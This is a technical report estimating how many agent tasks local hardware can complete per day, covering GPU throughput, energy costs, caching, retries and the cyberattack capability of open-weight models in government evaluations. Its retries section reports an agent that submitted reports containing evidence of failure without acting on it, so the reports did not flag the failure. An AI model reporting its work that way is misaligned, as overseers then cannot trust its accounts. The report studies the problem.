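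Arithmetic sets a second limit. A DGX Spark takes about 56 milliseconds to read the weights of the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. In that time it can do the arithmetic for about 100 tokens, so in theory it could serve about 100 short requests at once before arithmetic slowed it down. The M3 Ultra reads the weights three times faster but calculates more slowly, so arithmetic starts to limit it at about nine requests. The Mac can therefore be faster with one agent but slower with thirty. Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less at first, because different tokens use different experts and the machine has to read more of the model as requests are added.

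Luo and colleagues measured both ends of the range on their two workstation cards. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 48 tokens per second for a single request and 1,494 in total when chat requests arrived at 16 per second. The total is 31 times higher, but that ratio should be treated as approximate, because the roughly 20 simultaneous requests they report would produce only about 960 tokens per second at 48 each.

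### What Knoop and Holtmann measured

Knoop and Holtmann made the most detailed measurements on gaming cards, testing 79 combinations of card, model, number format and workload. They rented machines with one or two RTX 5060 Ti, 5070 Ti or 5090 cards and ran the models with vLLM, an open-source program that batches requests. The workloads were short chat-style requests, questions about long documents, and what they call an agentic test, which sent each request of about 2,000 tokens to one of three specialised versions of Qwen3-8B, chosen at random. The agentic test used no tools and each request was independent, so it resembles a busy office server more than an agent working through a long task.

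The table gives Knoop and Holtmann's results for Qwen3-8B at 4 bits on a single RTX 5090. They count only the tokens the model generates. We calculated the last column, which counts input and output tokens together, by assuming that every request used its full output allowance of 256 tokens in the short test and 512 in the others.

| Test | Input per request | Requests at once | Written per second, measured | Read and written per second, calculated |
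|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 256 | 64 | 4,678 | 9,400 |
| Agentic | 2,000 | 64 | 1,683 | 8,400 |
| Long documents | 8,000 | 8 | 411 | 7,000 |
| Long documents | 16,000 | 8 | 232 | 7,600 |
| Long documents | 32,000 | 4 | 94 | 6,100 |

Output falls by a factor of 50 from the first row to the last, while the total falls by only about a third. In later rows, the card has more to read for each token it writes, the caches are larger, and fewer requests fit in memory. The card does a similar amount of work throughout, but with long inputs most of it is reading.

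The formula in the first section divides tokens per second by tokens per attempt, and both figures must cover the same tokens. If a task's token budget includes the input, using only the writing speed would understate the card's capacity by a factor of 17 in the test with 8,000 tokens.

At each turn, an agent sends back its whole history plus a little new material, and good serving software reuses the cache for the old part. In a post about its own program, vLLM (2026) describes agent traffic as having long contexts and extensive cache reuse. Tests in which every long input is new may therefore understate how fast a card would run agents, provided there is enough memory to keep the old caches.

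The number format affected speed less than memory. With 8,000 tokens of input and eight requests at once, Qwen3-8B generated 260 tokens per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 411 in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. That is 1.58 times as fast, with weights almost four times smaller and the small loss of quality described in step one. The cache stayed at 16 bits, and the card still had to process all the input. The other 4-bit format, W4A16, reached 314. Gemma3-27B was faster in W4A16, at 112 tokens per second, than in NVFP4, at 98.

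GPT-OSS-20B was fast when inputs were short. It generated 4,844 tokens per second with 64 short requests on an RTX 5090, slightly more than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. On an RTX 5060 Ti, a 16 GB card, it generated 488 tokens per second, but the typical request waited 22 seconds for its first token, so some of the 64 were probably queued. With 32,000 tokens of input, the RTX 5090's output dropped to 100 tokens per second.

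The cheaper cards were slower, roughly in proportion to their launch prices. With 8,000 tokens of input, the RTX 5060 Ti wrote 115 tokens per second, the 5070 Ti 211 and the 5090 411. For short requests, Knoop and Holtmann calculate that the RTX 5090 delivers 3,404 tokens per second per $1,000 at its list price of $2,000. At November's price of about $6,500, the figure is about 1,050.

A second card added little speed. With 8,000 tokens of input, two RTX 5090s ran Qwen3-8B 1.29 times as fast as one, and Gemma3-12B 1.14 times as fast. Two RTX 5070 Ti cards were 1.57 times as fast as one. In the agentic test, two RTX 5090s were slower than one, at 1,492 tokens per second against 1,683. Knoop and Holtmann split every layer of the model between the two cards, which then had to exchange results at each layer. Gaming cards are poorly equipped for this. PhotonSpark's *Serving Qwen on two RTX 4090s*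 (2026) notes that a pair of RTX 4090s has no NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between cards.

If a model fits on one card, the owner can run a separate copy on each card. The copies don't need to exchange data, so two cards should do nearly twice the work of one. A capacity estimate can therefore count a two-card rig as two machines for such models. Splitting a model across cards makes sense when it is too large for one card or needs a longer context than one card can hold.

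### The same card with different software

Banterhearts, an anonymous research project, reports a much less encouraging result in *Technical Report 129* (2026). It ran up to eight agents on one RTX 4080 Laptop card, using three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Each agent waited for the answer to one request before sending the next. Eight agents together produced only 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens as one, and nearly all of that gain came from the second agent.

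The report also gives a maximum gain in total speed of 1.9 to 2.6 times, however many agents run. This theoretical limit comes from a curve fitted to the measurements, and it seems to contain an algebra mistake. In the fitted formula, each of N agents runs at 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)N) of the speed it would have alone, where s is a constant for each model. The total speed is N times that, which levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − s), but the report uses 1 ÷ s. With the report's values of s, the maximum is 1.6 to 2.2 times.

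Banterhearts first blamed the graphics card for the poor scaling. A second study, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 130* (2026), repeated the test on the same laptop with different serving software and came to the opposite conclusion. Going from one agent to eight increased total output as follows:

| Model | Ollama, one agent | Ollama, eight agents | vLLM, one agent | vLLM, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
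| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 175 | 248 | 149 | 559 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 130 | 162 | 61 | 319 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 196 | 259 | 105 | 457 |

Total output, in tokens per second, rose by 1.2 to 1.4 times with Ollama and by 3.8 to 5.2 times with vLLM. Ollama, as Banterhearts ran it, handled requests one at a time, so most agents spent their time waiting. The first study had already recorded a sign of this. Once the card started an answer, it wrote at the same speed no matter how many agents there were. vLLM worked on the requests together and read the weights once for all of them.

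Ollama ran 4-bit models, which made it faster with a single agent, while vLLM ran 16-bit ones. Batching saves more when the weights are larger, so this difference exaggerates vLLM's relative gain. But vLLM produced about twice as many tokens as Ollama despite its larger weights. The models were tiny, and tests with 27-billion-parameter models could give different ratios.

The choice of software thus accounts for much of the gap between the laptop's results and Knoop and Holtmann's. The rest comes from a faster card with more memory and from running up to 64 requests at once. An estimate of maximum capacity should assume batching, since the software is free. For the many owners who use the simplest program with its default settings, a figure closer to the speed of one stream is more realistic.

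Software can also speed up cards that people already own. *TriAttention* (2026) describes a method that reads only part of the cache and stores it at mixed precision. On an RTX 4090, the method raised a Llama model's output from 111 to 168 tokens per second for short answers and from 165 to 317 for longer ones.

A lone agent, however, often fails to reach even the single-stream speed, because the card has to process new input between turns and sits idle while the agent's tools run. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B worked through 50 programming tasks one at a time. The whole server drew 1,406 W on average and used 58.4 joules per token written, which implies about 24 tokens per second, half the 48 that the same cards reached when writing without interruption. Several agents sharing a card would fill many of each other's gaps.

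### Speeds by hardware generation

The table below lists the bandwidth and speed of the main machines. The calculated column gives the single-stream limit for Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits with an empty context. The measured values come from different models and loads, so they indicate what each machine can do but can't be used to rank them.

Most of the bandwidth figures come from tests. *AgentPerfBench* (2026), a set of speed tests for agent workloads, lists 936 GB per second for the RTX 3090, a 2020 card that is common second-hand. The RTX 4090's figure is Nvidia's specification. The newest machine is Apple's Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* lists its bandwidth as 1,200 GB per second and the price of the tested version, which has 256 GB of memory, as $12,299.

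| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth, GB per second | Calculated limit, tokens per second | Measured, model of 27 to 35 billion parameters | Measured, large mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 936 | 62 | – | too large |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 | 66 | – | too large |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,800 | 118 | 98–112 in total, Gemma3-27B, four requests | too large |
| Two RTX 5070 Ti | 32 GB | – | – | 58 in total, Gemma3-27B, four requests | too large |
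| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 | 18 | – | – |
| Mac Studio, M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 | 36 | – | – |
| Mac with M5 Max | 48 GB | – | – | 177, Ornith 1.5 35B-A3B | too large |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 or 512 GB | 1,200 | 79 | – | 28–114, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Two RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 192 GB | – | – | 48, Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits | – |

The M5 Ultra result is another community measurement, from RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote 28 to 114 tokens per second with contexts of 1,000 to 195,000 tokens, and read about 2,000 per second. It used multi-token prediction, and its file name suggests it was stored at about 2 bits per parameter, which may badly reduce its quality. Its memory use peaked at 194 GB, more than a 128 GB desktop has. Those desktops can run smaller mixture-of-experts models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Tom's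 Hardware used as its large test model for them.

An RTX 3090 can generate text a little over half as fast as an RTX 5090 because its memory bandwidth is a little over half as high. Older cards are further behind at processing input and can't do the newest 4-bit arithmetic directly, but they remain useful for agents that mainly generate text. The DGX Spark has four times the memory of an RTX 5090 but less than a sixth of the bandwidth. It suits mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but read little of it per token, and is a poor choice for running a single stream from a model that uses all its parameters for each token.

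Step one identified 27-billion-parameter models as the best fit for a single card. The most useful speed measurement for that class is Knoop and Holtmann's test of Gemma3-27B on the RTX 5090, because they ran it under load and it has the same number of parameters as the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The card wrote 98 to 112 tokens per second while reading about 1,600 to 1,800, or about 9 million tokens written and 145 million read in a full day. Qwen3.8-27B has a smaller cache for its context, so it may do better with many agents.

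### Power and the cost of electricity

Electricity is the only running cost that depends directly on the number of tokens. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, an RTX 5090 mostly drew between 290 and 500 W, an RTX 5070 Ti about 200 W and an RTX 5060 Ti about 130 W. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 small models on an older mid-range card, the RTX 4060 Ti. With 7-billion-parameter models, the card generated about 57 tokens per second and drew 118 to 130 W.

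The next table converts these measurements to energy and electricity cost per million tokens written. The costs use the two prices that Knoop and Holtmann give, $0.12 per kilowatt-hour for American businesses and about $0.27 for European ones. Their measurements and those of Zähl and colleagues cover only the graphics card, while Luo and colleagues measured the whole server. We calculated the costs in the last three rows and all costs at the European price.

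| Set-up | Part measured | kWh per million tokens | Cost at $0.12 | Cost at $0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-8B, 64 agentic requests | card | 0.054 | $0.006 | $0.014 |
| RTX 5090, Qwen3-8B, eight requests of 8,000 tokens | card | 0.24 | $0.029 | $0.065 |
| RTX 5090, Gemma3-27B, four requests of 8,000 tokens | card | 0.86 | $0.10 | $0.23 |
| RTX 4060 Ti, 7-billion models, one request | card | 0.7 | $0.08 | $0.18 |
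| Two RTX PRO 6000, Qwen3.8-27B, many chats | server | 0.26 | $0.03 | $0.07 |
| Two RTX PRO 6000, Qwen3.8-27B, one coding agent | server | 16.2 | $1.95 | $4.38 |

The last two rows come from the same machine and model. A lone coding agent used 63 times as much energy per token as a full load of chats, because the server draws almost the same power whether it writes for one request or many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the coding agent also had far more to read. Still, anyone who wants to run agents cheaply has a reason to run many at once.

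The rest of the computer adds to these figures. Knoop and Holtmann estimate that it adds 20 to 40% of the card's own use. It added 70 to 80% in the server that Luo and colleagues tested, but that server has two large processors and powerful fans, so a home computer should be closer to the lower estimate.

An RTX 5090 drew 353 W in the test of Qwen3-8B with 8,000 tokens of input. If it ran day and night at that power and the rest of the computer added 40%, the machine would use about 12 kWh a day, which costs $1.42 at the American price and $3.20 at the European one. The card, bought for $6,500 and used for two years, costs another $8.90 a day. Knoop and Holtmann count only electricity and use short requests when they describe running a model at home as 40 to 200 times cheaper than the cheapest commercial services. In the test with 8,000 tokens of input, buying the card at its November price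 adds about $0.25 to the cost of every million tokens written, several times the cost of the power.

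## Step three: turning tokens into completed tasks

A machine's speed in tokens per second doesn't translate directly into completed tasks per day. Most of the tokens in an agent's run are old text that the machine doesn't have to process again, the agent has to wait for its tools, and many of its attempts fail.

### Fresh, cached and generated tokens

An agent resends its whole history at each step, so the total number of tokens it sends grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 120,000 tokens long after 60 steps, but the agent has sent 3.66 million tokens in total, because it sent the first 2,000 sixty times, the next 2,000 fifty-nine times, and so on.

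An estimate has to separate tokens by how much processing they need. Fresh input is text the machine has to process in prefill, such as a web page the agent has just opened. Cached input is history whose keys and values are still in the KV cache, so it needs no prefill. Generated tokens are everything the model writes, including reasoning that no user sees, and they take decode time.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median step had about 119,000 tokens of cached input, 875 of fresh input and 214 generated tokens. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) reports a similar pattern on local hardware, with engineering agents running on a DGX Spark. Over 693 runs, 94.9% of the input came from the cache, and the machine had to compute only 6%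 of all the tokens counted, so treating every counted token as new work would overestimate the computation by a factor of about 17.

Cached input still slows decode, as step two explained, so the calculations below include that slowdown in the decode rate. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) estimate that reading the cache takes 3.7 watt-hours for a typical request to a large commercial model with 153,000 cached tokens, and that processing the same tokens afresh would add another 9.3. They have not validated their energy model on contexts this long, so the figures are rough.

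If the cache is lost, the model has to process the old text again. Zhu and colleagues found that such losses made the servers process 3.8 times as many additional tokens as the new text required. Most losses happened when the provider cleared the cache while a person was reading or thinking. An unattended agent has no such pauses. When a tool result triggered a step, 97.5% of the input came from the cache, compared with 84.4% when a person triggered it.

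Published token budgets can be hard to interpret for the same reason. A limit of 2.5 million tokens, like AISI's for short cyber tasks, allows much more work if cached input doesn't count towards it.

### The tasks-per-day formula

The formula in the first section used a single speed and a single token count. Separating the kinds of token gives a more accurate version:

*seconds per attempt = fresh input ÷ prefill rate + generated tokens ÷ decode rate + seconds waiting for tools*

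*successes per day = 86,400 × success rate ÷ seconds per attempt*

Suppose a task requires a machine to read 300,000 fresh tokens and generate 30,000, and the machine reads 3,000 tokens per second and writes 60. Reading takes 100 seconds and writing takes 500. If the tools respond instantly, each attempt takes ten minutes, so the machine can make 144 attempts a day. If one in three succeeds, it completes 48 tasks a day.

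The table changes one parameter at a time. The last row assumes 95% of the input would normally come from the cache, so without a cache the machine would have to process 6 million tokens per attempt.

| Change | Seconds per attempt | Successes per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 48 |
| Prefill twice as fast | 550 | 52 |
| Prefill half as fast | 700 | 41 |
| Decode twice as fast | 350 | 82 |
| Decode half as fast | 1,100 | 26 |
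| Success rate doubled | 600 | 96 |
| Success rate halved | 600 | 24 |
| Ten minutes of waiting for tools | 1,200 | 24 |
| No cache | 2,500 | 12 |

The success rate matters most, because the number of completed tasks is proportional to it. Decode speed matters next, because generating tokens takes five sixths of the time. Doubling the prefill speed adds only four tasks. Halving the number of tokens has the same effect as doubling the processing speed, so a model that reasons more briefly helps as much as a faster card.

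Whether faster prefill or faster decode helps more can depend on the hardware. At the theoretical limits calculated in step two for a 27-billion-parameter model, an M3 Ultra would spend 625 seconds reading and 556 writing, so faster prefill would help it slightly more. A DGX Spark would benefit much more from faster decode, since it would spend 162 seconds reading and 1,667 writing.

Tools take a larger share of the time when the model is faster. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, which used fast commercial servers, tools accounted for about 60% of the time it took to answer a request. Li and colleagues found that the DGX Spark's processor was busy 94% of the time in one set of tasks and about 80% in another, where the simulator was slower.

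### How many tokens a task takes

Published counts vary enormously. The table shows some of them, with the time each task would take at our illustrative speeds of 3,000 and 60 tokens per second, excluding the time tools take to run. We calculated these times ourselves, and we calculated the averages in the first row from totals given by Zhu and colleagues. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026) tests agents on programming tasks for graphics processors.

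| Task | Model | All input | Fresh input | Generated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding request, average | Claude and GPT models | 1.4 million | 60,000 | 4,800 | 2 minutes |
| Building a model of a power converter, one run | Flash-Next | 13.95 million | 478,000 | 102,000 | 31 minutes |
| Locating a fault in a power network, one run | Flash-Next | 7.91 million | 90,000 | 142,000 | 40 minutes |
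| Graphics programming task, average | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | 61,000 | at least 17 minutes |

Li and colleagues ran Flash-Next, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 176 billion parameters, on the DGX Spark. Its two runs actually took 80 and 177 minutes, because the Spark generates far fewer than 60 tokens per second. The fault-location run needed half as much input as the converter run but took more than twice as long, so the total token count was a poor guide to running time.

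Less capable models often need more tokens for the same task. On the two tasks in the table, the cloud model that Li and colleagues used for comparison generated only 5 to 6% as many tokens as Flash-Next. *4DCodeBench* (2026), a test in which agents write code to reconstruct moving scenes, reports an average of 247 steps and 39.6 million tokens per task for open-weight models, compared with 101 steps and 11.8 million tokens for closed ones. One Qwen configuration generated an average of 1.5 million tokens per task but ranked eleventh of 18. At 60 tokens per second, an average attempt would take about seven hours. A local model can therefore be slower both because it generates fewer tokens per second and because it needs more of them.

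The same model can also use very different numbers of tokens from one run of a task to the next. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The run that used the most tokens on a task typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Runs that used more tokens were not reliably more successful. In those runs, the models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

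The program that runs the agent matters too. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns trying to recover the missing information.

Speed tests for agents need careful reading because some count cached input. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test that measures hardware by replaying recorded coding sessions. The sessions come from three open-weight models working on real code repositories. Participants receive 500 of them for tuning, which contain 18,997 requests in total. The average request has about 27,000 input tokens, or about a million per session. The test simulates a delay for each tool call, typically about one second, and increases the number of simultaneous agents in stages.

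AgentPerf's main result is total throughput, which includes input served from the cache. A machine that processes 3,000 uncached tokens per second would show an input rate of 60,000 if 95% of its input were cached. Using that figure as the prefill rate in the formula would overstate the machine's reading speed by a factor of 20. The test replays recorded sessions, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would succeed.

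### Running attempts in parallel

Batching also increases the number of completed tasks. Li and colleagues found that four agents on a DGX Spark together produced 2.6 times as many tokens per second as one. If the same gain applied to the whole of each attempt in the illustrative case, the machine would make 374 attempts a day instead of 144 and complete 125 tasks instead of 48, though each attempt would take about 15 minutes instead of 10.

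Parallel agents can also use the processor while others wait. With ten minutes of waiting per attempt, one agent completes 24 tasks a day. A second agent could work during those ten minutes, which would bring the total back to nearly 48 even without gains from batching.

At the speeds in step two, an RTX 5090 running a 27-billion-parameter model with four requests at once would write the 30,000 tokens of an attempt every 286 seconds, and it could read the attempt's 300,000 fresh tokens in the same time. That makes about 300 attempts and 100 successes a day. But those requests had only 8,000 tokens of input each, so agents with longer histories would run more slowly.

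Memory limits how many agents a server can usefully run at once. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when the agents' caches no longer all fit in memory, the server deletes one agent's cache to make room for another's. When the first agent returns from its tool call, the server has to process its whole history again. At 3,000 tokens per second, processing a history of 100,000 tokens takes 33 seconds, while processing a new tool result of 3,000 tokens takes one second. If this happens at every step, adding agents can reduce the total work completed.

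Better scheduling can reduce the problem. Tiwari and colleagues changed vLLM to favour requests whose history was still in memory and to predict which agent would return soonest. Their version deleted caches up to 2.6 times less often and completed sessions up to 3.5 times faster. They designed it for servers with many users, so a home machine with two or three agents would probably gain less.

### imec's test of 64 coding tasks

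Few tests measure speed and success on the same machines. The Belgian research centre imec measured both in July 2026, using 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of long software-engineering problems. imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* reports the results for four self-hosted machines and for Claude Opus 4.8, which imec used over the internet. imec ran every model through the same agent program, Claude Code.

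| Model | Machine | Tasks solved | Sessions at a comfortable speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DGX Spark | 37.1%, all Qwen runs | 1, and slow |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One H200 | 37.1%, all Qwen runs | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four H200s | 41.9% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | Eight B200s | 63.3% | fewer than 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's servers | 62.5% | – |

Qwen3.6, the model that fits on one GPU, solved about 24 of the 64 tasks, and Opus solved 40. But the "single GPU" in imec's summary is an H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory. imec ran Qwen3.6 at 8 bits, so its weights alone take 35 GB, slightly more than an RTX 5090 can hold. A 4-bit copy would fit on the RTX 5090 but might solve fewer tasks.

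The DGX Spark, the only consumer machine in the test, was almost three times slower than Claude Code with Anthropic's own model. It produced many time-out errors with more than one or two sessions. The H200 generated at least 30 times as many tokens per second as the Spark with the same Qwen model.

From these figures, we roughly estimated how many tasks the Spark could complete. The H200 finished the set of 64 tasks in 28 minutes. At that rate, it would make about 3,300 attempts a day and solve about 1,200 tasks. If the Spark is 30 times slower, it would make about 110 attempts a day and solve about 40 tasks, which is close to the 48 in the illustrative case. The true number could be lower, because imec gives 30 as the minimum slowdown.

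Throughput on the H200 collapsed when imec ran more than 48 agent sessions. Imec attributes this to vLLM's default settings, competition between prefill and decode, and the size of the KV cache. A capacity estimate that multiplies one agent's speed by a large number of agents could therefore be badly wrong.

imec's success rate is probably already too low for the best local models, because newer Qwen models are much better at software engineering, as step one described. The agent program also affects the score. *AgentStop* (2026), a study of agents on consumer devices, reports that the older Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved only 18.8% of SWE-bench Verified when its only tool was a command line.

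### When retries help

A machine that costs little to run can try again after a failure. If each attempt at a task has a success rate *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Repeated attempts help only if the model can sometimes do the task. Five attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success if the model succeeds one time in three, but only 5% if it succeeds one time in a hundred.

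An average success rate doesn't show which of these situations applies. Qwen's 37.1% in imec's test could mean that it has a 37.1% chance on every task, in which case five attempts at each would solve about 90% of them. It could also mean that it always solves the same 24 tasks and never the other 40, in which case retries would add nothing. The truth is probably in between. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, all eight models solved the same 230 of the 500 tasks and failed the same 100, so success depended heavily on the task.

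Retries also require a way to recognise success. A programmer can run tests on a repaired program, but many other tasks have no automatic check. In the illustrative case, the machine produces 144 results a day, of which only 48 are right. If a person needs five minutes to check each result, checking a day's output takes 12 hours, so the person's time limits how many tasks get completed.

An agent's own report is not a reliable check on whether it completed the task. On the power-network tasks, Flash-Next failed four of its thirteen first attempts. In three of those four, it submitted a report that contained evidence of the failure but did not act on that evidence. Li and colleagues ignored the agent's reports and tested every result with a separate program.

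Some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be repeated safely even when the check is perfect. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, consider a task that allows two attempts and must succeed 95% of the time. Each attempt then needs a success rate of at least 78%, which rules out many small models, however cheap they are.

Failures can also take longer than successes. Li and colleagues therefore treat the two separately. In terms of time, their formula is:

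*time per success = time of a successful attempt + (1 − p) ÷ p × time of a failed attempt*

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents that repair software, found that Qwen Code used 44% more input and 38% more output when it failed. If we apply those percentages to the illustrative case, a failed attempt takes 834 seconds and the machine completes 38 tasks a day instead of 48.

When the success rate is low, failures take up nearly all the machine time. When Li and colleagues limited Flash-Next to 115,000 generated tokens per attempt, it built a working converter model in 1 of 48 attempts, so one success took about 70 hours of machine time. In 26 of those attempts, it used its whole budget before writing anything to the file. With double the budget, it succeeded in 32 of 62 attempts, and the machine time per success fell to 5.2 hours.

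Feedback during an attempt can help even more than a retry afterwards. On a task that involved choosing settings for a controller, Flash-Next succeeded in 3 of 160 attempts when it could submit only one answer, and in 15 of 16 when it could see each proposal simulated and then adjust it.

### Why long tasks punish small models

Step one showed that small differences in reliability per step become large over a long task. In an example from Siraj and Barbati, a model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets 99% right completes it 82% of the time.

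Siraj and Barbati tested this with 15 open-weight models on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. In one of their two tests, the agent had to keep track of a customer's orders and make the correct tool call at each step. The most reliable model made a mistake about once in 80 steps, and at that rate it would get through 100 steps without one only 28% of the time. Small models were energy-efficient only on short tasks. At 20 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model used a tenth as much energy per completed task as a 27-billion-parameter one, but at 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model used almost four times as much as an 8-billion-parameter one.

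By the formula above, longer tasks reduce the number completed per day because each attempt takes more time and fewer attempts succeed. The next table extends the illustrative case by assuming that doubling a task's length doubles the time per attempt and squares the success rate. It compares the original model with a stronger one that runs at the same speed.

| Task length | Success rate, weaker model | Successes per day | Success rate, stronger model | Successes per day |
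|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48 | 80% | 115 |
| Twice as long | 11% | 8 | 64% | 46 |
| Four times as long | 1.2% | 0.4 | 41% | 15 |

The stronger model completes about 2.4 times as many of the original tasks and 33 times as many of the longest ones. It would take 33 machines running the weaker model to complete as many of the longest tasks as one machine running the stronger model.

Real agents may do better than this because they can notice and correct mistakes, which the test by Siraj and Barbati did not allow. They can also do worse. Siraj and Barbati cite research by Sinha and colleagues showing that models make more errors when their earlier mistakes remain in the context.

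Checks along the way help a weak model most. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right and must complete 100 steps. If it can only check the result at the end, it needs about 169 attempts, or nearly 17,000 steps. If it can check after every 20 steps and repeat only the part that failed, it needs about 280 steps. A small model's success on a long task may therefore depend more on whether someone can divide the task into parts with checkable results than on the speed of the card.

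### Human-equivalent conversions

Capacity can be expressed as a number of workers, but this measure has several problems. If each of the 48 tasks would take a person an hour, the machine does 48 person-hours of work a day, the same as six people working eight-hour days.

The easiest mistake is to count attempts instead of successes. The machine makes 144 attempts a day, which would equal the work of 18 people, but two thirds of the results are wrong. Using the average task length can also overstate the machine's output. If the tasks take a person an hour on average but the model mostly solves the ones that take 15 minutes, its 48 successes are worth about 12 hours, or the work of one and a half people.

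How long a task takes a person is also a weak guide to how much computation it needs. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each software repair would take a developer. The rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. So there is no fixed rate for converting a machine's token output to human hours.

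Many conversions start from a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months, as Siraj and Barbati recount. A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how many it does in a day. A model with a one-hour horizon might take five minutes or three hours to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

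A model that can complete eight separate one-hour tasks may still fail at an eight-hour project. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would complete an eight-hour project about once in 256 attempts. A person who can do the one-hour tasks can usually do the project as well.

A leading model's horizon also doesn't apply to a home machine. Step one put the best single-card models about ten months behind the frontier. If that lag holds for long tasks, the leading model's horizon is about 2.7 times as long as a single-card model's if horizons double every seven months, or 5.7 times as long if they double every four. These ratios are our own extrapolation, and compounding errors could make the real gap larger.

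Finally, the tasks in such tests have clear instructions and a definite way to check the result. An employee also decides what to do next, asks for missing information and notices when the instructions are wrong. When a machine does only the well-defined part, someone else has to do the rest, and a human-equivalent figure leaves out that person's time. Most of these problems can be avoided by reporting how many tasks of a stated kind were completed, which model and machine were used, and how the results were checked.

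## What local capacity implies for cyberattacks

Cyberattack tests suit this kind of estimate because evaluators publish both the tokens they allow and how far each model gets. AISI's July 2026 study is especially useful because the models it tested include GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (Z.ai), which just fits in the memory of a 512 GB desktop when quantized to 4 bits.

### What AISI's tests found

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each covering one skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner, and 8 suit an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

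The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model it matched on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
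| Closed model it matched on the network | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | none; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Same run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $85 |

From these results, AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. In its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks.

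On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan. Running a home machine for longer won't help if the model lacks the skill, but a better agent program or an occasional hint from a person might help if it loses track.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly rates the model's cyber skills as close to those of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of difficult security puzzles, while Opus 4.8 solved 48% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI ran the model at 8 bits on data-centre processors. A 512 GB desktop has to run it at 4 bits, and nobody has measured how much that reduces its cyber skills.

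### Newer open-weight models

Open-weight models have improved since that study. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all closed. But Kimi K3 is far too large for any machine in the price table.

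GLM-5.3 matters more for this estimate. Zhipu released its weights on 25 August, according to noze's article *GLM-5.3*. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 753 billion parameters and attributes all the gains over GLM-5.2 to further training on the same base. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice on cyber tasks. Anyone whose desktop could run GLM-5.2 could therefore switch to a model much better at cyberattacks in August by downloading a new file.

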